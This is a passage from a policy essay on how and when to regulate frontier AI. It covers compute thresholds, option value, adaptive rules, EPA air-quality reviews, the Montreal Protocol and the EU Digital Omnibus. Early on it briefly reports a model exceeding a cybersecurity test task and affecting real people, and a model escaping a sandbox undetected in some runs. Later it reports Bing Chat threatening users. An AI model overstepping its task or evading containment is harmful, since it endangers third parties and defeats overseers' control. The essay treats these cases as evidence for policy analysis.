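| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Set in the bill, revisable by a state agency from 2027 | Developer's own plan | Reasonable care, as judged by a court |
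| California, New York and Illinois laws | Set in the statute | Developer's own framework | Developer's own framework |
| EU AI Act | Set in the Act, revisable by the Commission | "State of the art", with no named test | No fixed level |

Newsom's and Ball's strongest objections to SB 1047 concern its trigger, the test that determines which companies and models it would cover. Yet SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after vetoing SB 1047, uses the same threshold for training computation and lets only the legislature change it, making it more rigid than SB 1047 in that respect. An outdated trigger applies a law to the wrong companies or models, but the law's duties may still make sense.

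Test methods can change within months. In 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity challenge with open internet access, which was then AISI's standard practice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the task in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. AISI reported the incident in August and paused its riskiest cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that by 1 October it had restricted internet access, added live monitoring and reassessed the design of its tests. If a statute had required the original method, developers might have had to keep running an unsafe test until the law changed.

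A pass mark requires a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, so better science alone can't settle it. Whether a model passes can also depend on a small choice about which runs to count. In the sandbox test, the 45% figure excludes the 64% of runs in which Claude Mythos 5.2 refused to try. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs there. Under a legal limit of 20%, it would then pass only if refusals were counted.

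Developers are still changing their own risk thresholds. Anthropic's August report lists new thresholds for two risks, the automation of AI research and the development of novel biological and chemical weapons. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. A company can revise a threshold that no longer makes sense or loosen one that has become inconvenient, and writing the threshold into law would prevent both.

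The effect of a pass mark can also change. For example, US employment guidance has long led companies to check whether they hire people from protected groups at a rate at least 80% of the majority's. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) points out that this rule may resemble a quota when an algorithm applies it strictly.

### Can a law leave the method open?

Supporters of regulation can reply that a law need not name a test. It can require a result, such as reasonable care to prevent catastrophe, or a process, such as writing and following a safety plan. Most current frontier AI laws take this approach, and the EU's requirement to use state-of-the-art methods lets the expected tests change without an amendment.

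SB 1047 also left the method open. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* (2024) that it mostly required developers to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. The fear of immature tests therefore applies to few of the laws and bills that legislators have considered. AISI has also avoided mandates so far. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it acknowledges that AI progress has outpaced several ways of managing risk, and offers to help develop best practice that could later inform formal standards.

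But a flexible duty is harder to enforce. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* uses a comparison from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is an imperfect proxy for safe driving, since some people drive safely above it and others dangerously below it, but it is much easier to follow and enforce than an instruction to "drive safely".

Frontier AI regulators may struggle with such an instruction even more than traffic police would, because developers know far more about the models than regulators do. Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* argues that technical and legal experts lack the shared vocabulary that regulators would need to challenge a provider's assessment of itself. If a law required Anthropic to assess misalignment risk "adequately", a regulator could quote the criticism of its evidence in METR's reviews, and Anthropic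 could reply that the METR researchers agreed with its conclusion. Without a clearer standard, a court would have trouble deciding whether the company had broken the law.

This is a serious weakness, but naming a test in the statute seems a poor solution when methods change so quickly. Legislators could more safely specify what outside reviewers are allowed to see. For the misalignment review, METR worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. For the review of automated research, Anthropic also shared extensive non-public data, and METR could disclose whether redactions had affected its findings. A law could require this second kind of access regardless of which tests were in use.

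## Whether to regulate now or wait for better information

If tests for frontier models become outdated within months, legislators have a reason to wait for better ones. But developers keep releasing models in the meantime, and an industry may get harder to regulate as it grows. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980).

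### Collingridge's dilemma

Early in a technology's life, a government can easily change its course, but nobody knows enough about the harms to say what to change. By the time the harms are clear, control has become "costly and slow" because businesses, habits and other technologies have grown up around the technology. Collingridge gives the example of an early British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads. Its members could hardly have foreseen smog or a million road deaths a year.

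Better forecasting may not help much. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, explains that young technologies are still changing, and that their effects become evident only as people deploy them widely and build them into the economy.

Genus and Stirling write in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018) that scholars often cite the dilemma but seldom engage with Collingridge's answer to it. He thought people should expect to be wrong and so prefer decisions they can correct. He called the cost of fixing a mistaken decision its control cost. If nobody can estimate that cost in advance, he advised choosing the option with low fixed costs, since society loses less by abandoning it. He distrusted projects with long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and specialised infrastructure, such as nuclear power and the US space shuttle.

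Collingridge's advice to favor technologies that are easy to correct also applies to laws. A disclosure duty does well by this standard because it is easy to set up and easy to drop. A licensing system with its own agency, laboratories and approved tests does worse. But a government that follows Collingridge also has to consider whether a light rule would leave companies free to make AI itself hard to correct.

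Collingridge also worried about relying on a few experts. Genus and Stirling recount his example of Kehoe, the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings determined the limit for safe exposure. That limit was too high, so it gave people false reassurance.

Genus and Stirling find two main gaps in Collingridge's remedy. He never explained who should take part in correcting decisions, or how people with little power could prevail over established interests. His preference for small, reversible steps is also poorly suited to problems such as climate change, which seem to require large changes quickly. The first gap matters more for AI law, because a legislature's legal power to correct a rule is of little use if the companies the rule favours can block the correction.

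### The value of waiting

Economists have worked out when it is worth keeping a decision open. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered wild land that people could preserve or develop. Development can't be undone, but people may learn later how much they value the land, and preserving it now lets them make the choice then. Arrow and Fisher showed that this flexibility has its own value, so even someone indifferent to risk should develop less land than a comparison of average costs and benefits would suggest.

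Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). In their simplest example, a factory costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $200 today. Next year the price will either rise to $300 or fall to $100, with equal probability, and then stay there. At 10% interest, building today has an expected profit of $600. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth about $773. By waiting, the firm gives up a year of sales but avoids being stuck with a factory that loses money if the price falls.

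Waiting has this extra value only if the firm cannot recover its spending, useful information is on the way, and the opportunity will still be there next year. Opponents of early AI mandates can reasonably argue that the first two conditions hold, because companies could not recover the money they spend on compliance and researchers are learning a great deal about the models. The third condition is more doubtful. If Callander is right that AI companies are gaining the power to block new laws, legislators who wait may no longer be able to act.

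Waiting can also do irreversible damage. Charles Kolstad studied both kinds of irreversibility in *Fundamental Irreversibilities in Stock Externalities* (1996), with greenhouse gases as the main example. Society has a reason to wait because it cannot recover what it spends on equipment to cut emissions if warming turns out to be mild. It also has a reason to act, since the gases already in the air will stay there if warming turns out to be severe. This second reason is weaker if people can make up for early emissions by cutting more later. In Kolstad's climate policy simulations, the sunk investment in equipment mattered more than the lasting emissions.

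Pindyck made a similar comparison in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (2000). Regulation has sunk costs, but preventing lasting damage brings what he called a sunk benefit. In a 2002 follow-up, he found that greater uncertainty favoured waiting, because adopting a policy committed society to a series of future cuts in pollution, while waiting a little longer added only a little more.

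That result depends on the assumption that the government cannot reverse the policy but can adopt it at any time. Neither condition is certain for AI. Adopting a strict rule is much less of a commitment if the legislature can easily relax it later, and a short delay is much more of one if the industry can block later laws.

Preserving the power to regulate later is different from waiting, because it may require some laws now. Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that anyone who thinks transformative AI is possible should favour radical efforts to keep governments' options open.

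### A worked example

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much it matters whether legislators can change their first choice. Suppose a strict rule costs society 4 in each of two periods. It averts harm worth 20 per period if AI is highly dangerous, and none if the danger is low. A light rule costs nothing and averts no harm. The probability of high danger is 0.15, and everyone learns the level of danger after the first period.

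In a single period, the strict rule averts 3 on average (0.15 × 20) and costs 4, for a net loss of 1. Legislators who ignored the second period would choose the light rule.

Let *u* be the chance that legislators tighten a light rule if the danger turns out to be high, and let *r* be the chance that they relax a strict rule if the danger turns out to be low.

Starting with the light rule yields nothing in the first period. In the second, an upgrade is worth 16 (the harm averted minus the cost) if the danger is high. The expected value is 0.15 × 16 × *u*, or **2.4*u***.

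If legislators start with the strict rule, society loses 1 in the first period. If the danger is high, they keep the rule and society gains 16, which adds 2.4 on average. If the danger is low, they try to relax the rule and fail with probability 1 − *r*. Society loses 4 when they fail, so the expected loss is 0.85 × 4 × (1 − *r*). The expected total is **1.4 − 3.4(1 − *r*)**.

| Chance that a strict rule is relaxed (*r*) | Value of starting strict | Starting strict is better if *u* is below |
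|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 1.06 | 0.44 |
| 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | −0.3 | Never |

If legislators could always change either rule, starting light would be better by 1, the first period's loss. Starting strict can be better only because legislators sometimes fail to tighten a light rule. If they are certain to relax a strict rule, starting strict is better when the chance that they would tighten a light one is below 58%. If the chance that they relax a strict rule is only 50%, starting strict is worse even if they would never tighten a light one.

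Failing to relax a strict rule when danger is low causes a loss of 4, while failing to upgrade a light rule when danger is high causes a loss of 16. But low danger is nearly six times as likely as high danger, so the expected loss from a stuck strict rule is larger. This comparison is sensitive to the probability of high danger. If that probability were 0.20, the strict rule would break even in the first period, and starting strict would be the better choice whenever *r* was greater than *u*. If it were below about 0.11, starting strict could never be the better choice.

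People who disagree about early AI laws may be disagreeing about politics as much as about danger. Two legislators could both put the danger at 15% and still choose differently because one expects industry to block every attempt to strengthen the law later, while the other expects auditors and agencies to defend every existing requirement.

The example can also represent a test that becomes outdated. Suppose the strict rule names a test that averts only 10 in the second period, and legislators cannot replace it. If the danger is high, keeping the rule is now worth 6, which adds only 0.9 on average. Starting strict then yields −0.1 even if relaxation is certain, so the light rule is better for any value of *u*. Being able to relax the rule doesn't help, because legislators facing high danger would want a better test, and dropping the old one would leave them without any.

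### What the example leaves out

The example's most important omission is irreparable harm. It assumes that the harm from a bad first period ends with that period. Suppose instead that the harm continues through the second period and adds another loss of 20, whatever legislators do by then. An early strict rule would avert both losses if the danger were high. The rule's first-period value would rise from −1 to 2, and its total value to 4.4 − 3.4(1 − *r*). Starting strict would then be better even if an upgrade were certain, as long as the chance of relaxation was above about 41%.

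An engineered pandemic or a permanent loss of control over AI would be far worse than this, and upgrading the rules afterward might come too late to matter. If people could learn that the danger was high only by suffering the catastrophe, waiting for that information would not help them prevent it.

This argument can justify almost any precaution if the imagined loss is large enough, however unlikely that loss is. A strict rule also has to prevent the catastrophe, and one that relies on an immature test might not. Restrictions can also cause permanent losses, for example by delaying a treatment that would have saved lives. Still, someone who thinks unrecoverable harm is reasonably likely, and that a feasible rule would reduce it, has a much stronger case for acting early than one based on the original numbers.

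The assumption that everyone learns the truth on schedule is also optimistic. Given METR's doubts about Anthropic's methods, legislators might still disagree about which case they were in after several years of better tests.

The first rule would itself change *u* and *r*, because either kind of law gives some people a reason to defend it, and disclosure may reveal problems that make an upgrade more likely. No one has good estimates of either number for frontier AI because the laws are so new.

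### Economic models of AI adoption

Economists have also modelled how quickly society should adopt AI while people are still learning about its harms. Their conclusions differ mainly because they make different assumptions about how people learn.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy with many sectors that can each switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster. If it does, some of the sectors using it cannot switch back, and the damage is greater the more capable the technology has become.

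In this model, each year without a disaster makes people a little more confident that none is coming. Acemoglu and Lensman set the initial chance of disaster at 20%, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because they also count lesser harms. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. Under those assumptions, 20 years without a disaster reduce that chance only to about 8%.

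Society should therefore adopt the technology slowly, starting with the sectors where it could do the least damage, and speed up later. In their example, the damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and half the sectors cannot switch back. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%.

A technology that improves faster should spread more slowly, because faster improvement also makes a disaster worse, and a short delay sacrifices little of the benefit when most of it lies far in the future. This result reverses for sectors where the possible damage is smaller than the output.

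Companies would adopt the technology too quickly if left alone, because they bear only part of the damage. A tax could slow them down. Acemoglu and Lensman also show that a regulator could help by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk had fallen.

All this assumes that people learn at the same speed however widely they use the technology. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, considers the case where they learn by using it. Delay then postpones the knowledge as well as the benefits. This generally favours faster adoption, because people discover harms sooner and can respond to them. The case is stronger if they can later reverse the adoption.

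It is doubtful that they could, and Gans himself thinks AI will probably have consequences that are difficult to reverse. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), he recommends small experiments that could reveal harms early enough to limit the damage. He prefers these experiments to a pause, but they are also quite different from releasing every model widely and waiting to see what happens.

The two assumptions about learning probably suit different harms. Researchers probably can't find out how chatbots affect children's education without observing many children who use them. They can learn something about a model's ability to attack computers before its release, and they shouldn't wait for real attacks to learn the rest. A single speed limit for all AI would suit neither case well.

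*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) adds to the problem a developer that is more optimistic than the rest of society about the harm its model might cause. The regulator cannot observe how optimistic the developer is. The developer can release the model to everyone or test it first on a limited group. Testing on a larger group is more likely to produce useful information but exposes society to more harm.

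Economists often recommend taxing companies for the harm they cause. That works for AI if everyone agrees about the risks. But an optimistic developer expects to cause little harm, so the prospect of a future tax doesn't deter it enough. A tax charged in advance would have to be higher for more optimistic developers, who could then pay less by pretending to be pessimistic.

Guerreiro and colleagues find that a two-stage rule works better. If the expected harm is small enough, the regulator allows a full release. Otherwise it permits a limited test, then uses the results to decide whether to approve or withdraw the model. The right test size depends on how the expected value of the information compares with the expected harm from each additional user. An unregulated developer would test on too many people because it ignores most of the harm to others and underestimates the rest.

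They see a real example of such a test in Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, although Anthropic chose that approach itself. The example also suggests a limit to the theory, which treats a small test as fairly safe because it assumes that harm grows in proportion to the number of users. A single user could do enormous damage with an AI model capable of helping to build a weapon.

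The recommendation also depends heavily on the details. In the January 2024 version of the paper, Guerreiro and colleagues found that neither regulatory approval nor mandatory testing was enough to reach the best outcome, and favoured combining tests with liability when testing was cheap. The 2026 version assumes that the regulator can reverse the first release. If the regulator cannot reverse it, testing serves no purpose, and the regulator should allow models whose expected benefits outweigh their expected harms and forbid the rest.

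These models describe what a regulator should do if it can act on what it learns. Acemoglu and Lensman's planner can revise its plan at every moment, and Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles's regulator can withdraw an AI model as soon as the test results arrive. In the worked example, this would mean setting both *u* and *r* to 1. The models give good reasons to start small and learn, but a legislature that may get only one chance to pass a law needs to know how far their conclusions hold when it can't act on what it learns later.

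### The dispute over evidence

During the fight over SB 1047, the argument about when to regulate became an argument about evidence. Five days before Newsom vetoed the bill, 17 academics published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024). They wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of the risks should meet a high standard. They warned that major laws passed without a clear understanding of the risks could do more harm than good.

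This resembles the argument for option value, since a policy that commits society to more should need more evidence. But the statement did not define "highly committal" or specify how much evidence would be enough. The AI newsletter Transformer noted that many of those calling for evidence at the time also doubted that AI could ever cause a catastrophe.

In the best-known reply, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that the available evidence is biased because companies choose what to disclose and some harms are harder to measure than others. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report explaining what had gone wrong, so outside researchers learned much less than they could have.

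A good safety record can also be misleading. The space shuttle *Challenger* completed nine successful flights before it was destroyed on its tenth launch in 1986, and Casper and colleagues think those successes made engineers more likely to neglect the warnings. Someone who waited for evidence of actual harm would have had none until that launch.

Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence with the tactics of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which used scientific uncertainty to delay regulation. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". According to Casper and colleagues, five of the statement's 17 signatories had business interests in AI that it did not disclose. A note added in October 2024 acknowledged unlisted affiliations without naming them. Readers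 should have known about the signatories' interests, but those interests don't show that the argument was wrong.

Casper and colleagues more usefully distinguish between two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, while process rules govern how they go about it. A ban on a food ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement for nutrition labels is a process rule. Limited knowledge can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to require labels sooner, because process rules produce information and usually cost much less.

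They list 15 such measures, including registration of frontier models, risk assessments by the developer and by outsiders, incident reports and whistleblower protection. They also defend using training computation to decide who must register. A badly chosen threshold will make some companies do unnecessary paperwork, but this is much less harmful than failing to notice a dangerous model. The same mistake would matter much more in a law that banned models above the threshold.

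This answers much of the case for waiting. Concern that tests are immature is a reason to be careful about pass marks and bans, but a weak reason for letting developers conceal their results. The original statement did not really oppose mandatory disclosure either. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues wrote that transparency requirements would help researchers analyse risks, and suggested that a registry of capable models might be useful. Five of them later worked on the California report by Bommasani and colleagues, which preceded the state's disclosure law.

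The distinction does less to address the fear that disclosure will become permanent. When critics object that process rules could lead to heavier regulation, Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the new information persuaded policymakers, which is how democracies should work. But policymakers can be persuaded and still lose the vote. The chance of an upgrade, *u*, depends on whether people discover the danger and whether legislators can then act. If the chance of discovery is 80% and the chance that legislators can then act is 50%, *u* is only 0.4. Even if better disclosure made discovery certain, *u* would rise only to 0.5.

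Bommasani, Arora and colleagues proposed something that might raise the second figure: a blueprint, drawn up by researchers and policymakers, that matches possible developments, such as a specific capability or a demonstrated harm, to candidate responses. People who disagree about whether a danger will appear could still agree in advance on what to do if it did. Casper and colleagues found the plan too vague to act on. It would also bind nobody unless a legislature wrote the conditions into law, and legislators would then have to decide which test showed that a condition had been met.

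## The case for rules built to be revised

Lawmakers who take both fears seriously could pass a law now and write into it how and when it will change. In the worked example, such a law would raise both *u*, the chance that legislators tighten a light rule that proves too weak, and *r*, the chance that they relax a strict rule that proves unnecessary. Risk scholars call this approach planned adaptive regulation. IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018), the record of a 2016 conference, applied the idea to self-driving cars, synthetic biology and precision medicine.

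### Ways to plan for revision

A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless the legislature renews it, so the rule's opponents don't need to win a vote to repeal it. The 1994 federal ban on some semi-automatic weapons, for example, ended in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. Renewal can also become a habit. A Patriot Act power to demand business records was due to end in 2005, but Congress kept extending it until 2020.

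Suppose the strict rule in the worked example has a sunset clause and expires after the first period. If the danger is low, nobody renews it. If the danger is high, legislators renew it with probability *k*. The rule's expected value is then −1 + 2.4*k*, compared with 1.4 − 3.4(1 − *r*) without the clause, where *r* is the probability that legislators would relax an unnecessary rule. If *r* is 0.5, the clause helps whenever *k* is above about 0.29. If *r* is 0.9, *k* has to be above about 0.86. A sunset clause therefore suits places where strict rules tend to stay in force after they prove unnecessary. It is riskier for a disclosure law, because legislators who can't agree on something stronger may end up with no law at all.

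Legislators can instead schedule reviews. The European Commission's *Article 112* page lists the reviews the AI Act requires. The Commission must consider every year whether to change the lists of prohibited practices and high-risk uses, and it must evaluate the Act more broadly by August 2028 and every four years after that. But a review may produce only a report that nobody has to act on.

Delegated power goes further by letting an agency change parts of the law. In the EU, the Commission can use a delegated act to amend non-essential parts of a law unless Parliament or the Council objects. The AI Act lets the Commission change the training-compute threshold this way, but not add an audit duty for frontier models. An agency may also leave such a power unused.

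A law can also tighten automatically when a stated condition is met. In 1984, Congress told the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set treatment standards for hazardous waste, and barred companies from putting the waste in landfills if the agency missed the final deadline. The EPA issued the last standards in May 1990, the month the ban would have begun. A frontier AI law could similarly impose a strict duty if the regulator had not set a standard for safety frameworks by a certain date. Tying the duty to a test result would be harder, because developers would have a reason to keep their models' scores below the threshold and the test might become outdated. A date is harder to manipulate, but it doesn't reflect how dangerous the models have become.

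Finally, a government can try a rule on a few companies first. The AI Act requires EU countries to set up regulatory sandboxes, in which companies develop and test AI systems under a regulator's supervision. Legislators have postponed the deadline for these until 2027, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. A pilot could show what an audit costs and whether auditors can do it. It probably couldn't show whether the audit prevents a rare catastrophe, since a few companies would be unlikely to cause one during the trial even without the audit.

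### How rarely regulators do this

McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, searched for US programmes that had committed in advance to re-examine a rule from scratch and had gathered new evidence for the review. They found 32 reported initiatives, mostly in environmental, health and safety regulation, but only five met both conditions.

More than half of the 32 initiatives failed an earlier check on whether they had happened and had changed anything substantial. Six of those that failed were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that any agency had kept them. Some other agencies changed rules without studying their effects. The federal highway safety agency published a series of studies of its past rules, but the staff the researchers interviewed knew of no rule that it had adjusted as a result.

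Presidents Carter, Reagan, George H. W. Bush and Clinton all told agencies to review their existing rules. Only Bush's 90-day review in 1992 produced a public account of what agencies did, and even the economist Murray Weidenbaum, who had advised on the effort, had difficulty identifying specific changes.

The five successes covered air pollution, aviation safety, drug safety, and nutrition standards for people and animals. The search was informal and may have missed others. Still, these are important programmes. McCray and colleagues noticed that agencies had not chosen this approach themselves. Congress, for example, imposed the air pollution reviews.

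In all five programmes, the people who assess the evidence are separate from those who change the rule. This separation is clearest in aviation, where the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft. After cargo doors failed in flight on some DC-10s, critics accused the FAA, among others, of resisting the board's recommendations, and Congress made the board independent in 1975. The board has since made well over 10,000 recommendations across all forms of transport, and the authorities have implemented more than 80% of them. Britain's AISI is in a somewhat similar position, since it tests AI models but does not regulate them.

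Planned reviews also give people a reason to fund research on whether a rule is right, which few would do if they expected the rule to be permanent. Before the reviews of the standard for airborne particles, Congress supported a ten-year research programme on the particles' health effects. The EPA had at first regulated all suspended particles, mainly because of visible smoke. As studies linked smaller particles to illness, it switched to particles under 10 micrometres across, and later added a limit for those under 2.5. Regulators of frontier models may also need to change what they measure as well as how much they allow.

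### Fifty years of late air-quality reviews

In 1977, Congress required the EPA to review the air standards by the end of 1980 and every five years after that, but the agency has missed review dates. An independent committee checks the science before the agency decides. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Regulatory Tracker* (2025), the EPA must base the standards on public health and welfare alone and may not consider the cost of revising them.

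The EPA missed the first deadline for five of the six pollutants. GAO, Congress's auditor, reported in *Air Quality Standards* (1986) that two reviews had finished four years late and that the agency expected to complete the other three in 1989. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *EPA’s Woeful Deadline Performance Raises Questions About Agency Competence* counted 200 regulations issued since 1993 under three Clean Air Act programmes, including this one, and found that 196 were late, by more than five and a half years on average. The institute is a free-market think tank and a critic of the agency, but other accounts of the air reviews also describe long delays.

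The Clean Air Act lets private citizens sue the EPA for missing a deadline, and some reviews began only after a court ordered them. Yeatman (2014) objects that the EPA has far more deadlines than it has the resources to meet. Whoever sues can then decide which duty the agency handles first, and the plaintiffs are nearly always national environmental groups. The agency still completed reviews for all six pollutants, tightening some standards and relaxing others.

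A court can enforce a deadline for a review more easily than it can ensure the review is careful. In 2018, the EPA announced plans to speed up its reviews and at the same time disbanded a panel of specialists that had advised on them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Ozone and Particulate Matter Air Standards* (2020). In 2020, the EPA finished its reviews of the ozone and fine particle standards and left both unchanged.

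Jenner & Block's *NAAQS* (2026) reports that reviews of five of the six pollutants were overdue again by April 2026. The due dates below are five years after the last review.

| Pollutant | Current standard set | Last review, with no change | Next review due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | 2015 | 2020 | 2025 |
| Sulphur dioxide | 2010 | 2019 | 2024 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 2010 | 2018 | 2023 |
| Lead | 2008 | 2016 | 2021 |
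| Carbon monoxide | 1971 | 2011 | 2016 |

This time nobody had sued to force the reviews because, according to Jenner & Block, environmental groups expect to dislike the results under the Trump administration. For the sixth pollutant, fine particles, the EPA adopted a tighter standard in February 2024. After the change of administration, it asked a court to strike down that standard, which would restore the 2012 standard.

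The right to sue therefore helps mainly when someone who can afford a lawsuit expects a review to favor them. Otherwise the old standard stays in force, and the agency faces no penalty for the delay. The 1984 waste law avoided this problem because a missed deadline would have led to a ban.

### The Montreal Protocol's adjustments

The best example of rules that tightened as planned is the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987). It originally required developed countries to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons, refrigerants and aerosol gases that damage the ozone layer, by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 the parties agreed to end that use by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996.

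They could move this quickly because the treaty lets them cut a listed chemical faster through an adjustment, without the amendment they would need to control a new one. An amendment binds only the countries that ratify it. For an adjustment, the parties try to reach consensus, and if they fail, a two-thirds majority can decide, provided it includes majorities of both the developing and the developed countries voting. The treaty clause quoted in the International Environmental Agreements Database Project's *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol* makes the decision binding on every party, including those that voted against it, normally six months after formal notice.

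The parties to the Montreal Protocol base adjustments on reports from expert panels, which assess the science, environmental effects and available technology at least every four years. A government that wants a faster phase-out can therefore point to an agreed account of the damage and the substitutes. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists adjustments from seven meetings between 1990 and 2018.

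Amendments take longer. Countries agreed in 2016 to add hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which warm the climate but do not harm the ozone layer. Nine years later, 169 of the 198 parties had ratified the amendment, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025).

The ozone layer is now healing. The panels have also helped reveal where the treaty is not working as intended. Their 2018 assessment, published by the US agency NOAA, reported that eastern Asia's emissions of one banned CFC had risen since 2012. In 2025 they still could not explain why atmospheric measurements indicated far higher HFC-23 emissions than countries' reports and other estimates did.

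This success would be hard to copy for frontier AI. The parties to the treaty had already agreed that use of certain chemicals should fall, so an adjustment only had to settle how fast. Chemical companies could also profit by selling substitutes. Governments have no comparable agreement on what frontier developers should do less of, and a company asked to hold back a model may have nothing to sell in its place. The procedure might still work for narrower duties that people already agree on, such as protecting model weights from theft. Experts could then raise the required security as attacks improved.

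### The Digital Omnibus

The EU has already changed its AI law. Schiff (2026), in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, expected major updates to become more difficult once the AI Act had passed. The Act took more than three years to go from the Commission's proposal in April 2021 to entry into force in August 2024, while an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took just over eight months.

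| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2025 | Commission proposes the Omnibus |
| 13 March 2026 | Council agrees its position |
| 7 May 2026 | Parliament and Council reach a deal |
| 29 June 2026 | Council gives final approval |
| 8 July 2026 | Signature |
| 24 July 2026 | Publication |
| 27 July 2026 | Entry into force |

The Omnibus mainly postponed deadlines. Rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or border control, will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI built into products such as medical devices, the date moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The duties for frontier models already applied, and the Omnibus did not postpone them.

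The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the reasons. The technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities meant to enforce the rules. Legislators were responding to these delays, not to evidence that high-risk systems had turned out to be safe. They had set a start date on the assumption that the standards and authorities would be ready in time.

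The deadline also helps explain the speed. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) notes that legislators separated these amendments from a larger package to pass them before 2 August. They met the deadline with six days to spare, while the package's changes to privacy and data law were still under negotiation.

The Omnibus permanently weakened some other duties. The original Act required companies to ensure that their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI, whereas they now need only take measures to support it. But legislators also made the Act stricter in places. They banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, effective 2 December 2026. They gave the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for general-purpose models, wider powers to inspect and fine companies.

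### Is it easier to loosen a rule than to tighten it?

The Omnibus is better evidence about *r* than about *u*. It suggests that the EU can quickly postpone a burdensome duty when companies and officials both say they are not ready. It is much weaker evidence about whether the EU could add, for example, outside audits for frontier developers against their wishes. The new ban shows that legislators can also tighten the Act quickly, but it covers a harm that is easy to recognise, and few companies would publicly defend making such images.

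In other cases, revision has both loosened and tightened rules. New York weakened the RAISE Act before its duties began. The air reviews produced both stricter and looser standards, and the parties to the Montreal Protocol mostly tightened theirs. Before a rule takes effect, loosening it does seem easier than tightening it, because companies can ask for more time without arguing that the rule is wrong, and the people it would have protected may not notice the delay.

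Companies often object to frequent revision. A firm that expects a rule to change has a reason to delay spending on compliance. Some firms that prepared for August 2026 spent money earlier than they needed to, and they may be slower to prepare for the 2027 date. The Commission had proposed starting the high-risk duties once standards and guidance were ready, with the new dates as the latest possible start. According to Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal* (2026), Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead because they hoped these would be clearer and more predictable.

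Each review is also a new opportunity to lobby. McCray and colleagues expected critics of existing rules to welcome reviews, but found little organised support for them from any side. They suspect that companies prefer a poor rule to a changing one, and that public-interest groups fear they would be at a disadvantage each time a rule reopens. An independent scientific panel can limit how much of the argument is open to lobbying, but a government can disband the panel, as the EPA did in 2018.

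Reviews need staff too. Some officials told McCray and colleagues that they barely had the resources to write new rules, let alone re-examine old ones. The human nutrition standards were once reviewed about every five years, but after 1995 the programme lost its core funding and had to find sponsors for each review. The Omnibus requires the Commission to give the AI Office adequate resources, including enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but leaves the amount to the EU's ordinary budget process. The Commission could therefore have the legal power to update the AI Act but lack the staff to work out what should change.

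## How easily training-compute thresholds can be changed

A compute threshold is the number of training FLOP above which a legal duty applies to a model or its developer. It should be one of the easiest parts of an AI law to revise, since the number can change without altering the duties. The European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP without a new law. In 2025, France, Germany and the experts who drafted the safety chapter of the Act's code of practice all called for an update, but the threshold was still 10²⁵ FLOP when the Commission gained its enforcement powers in August 2026.

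### Counting the computation in a training run

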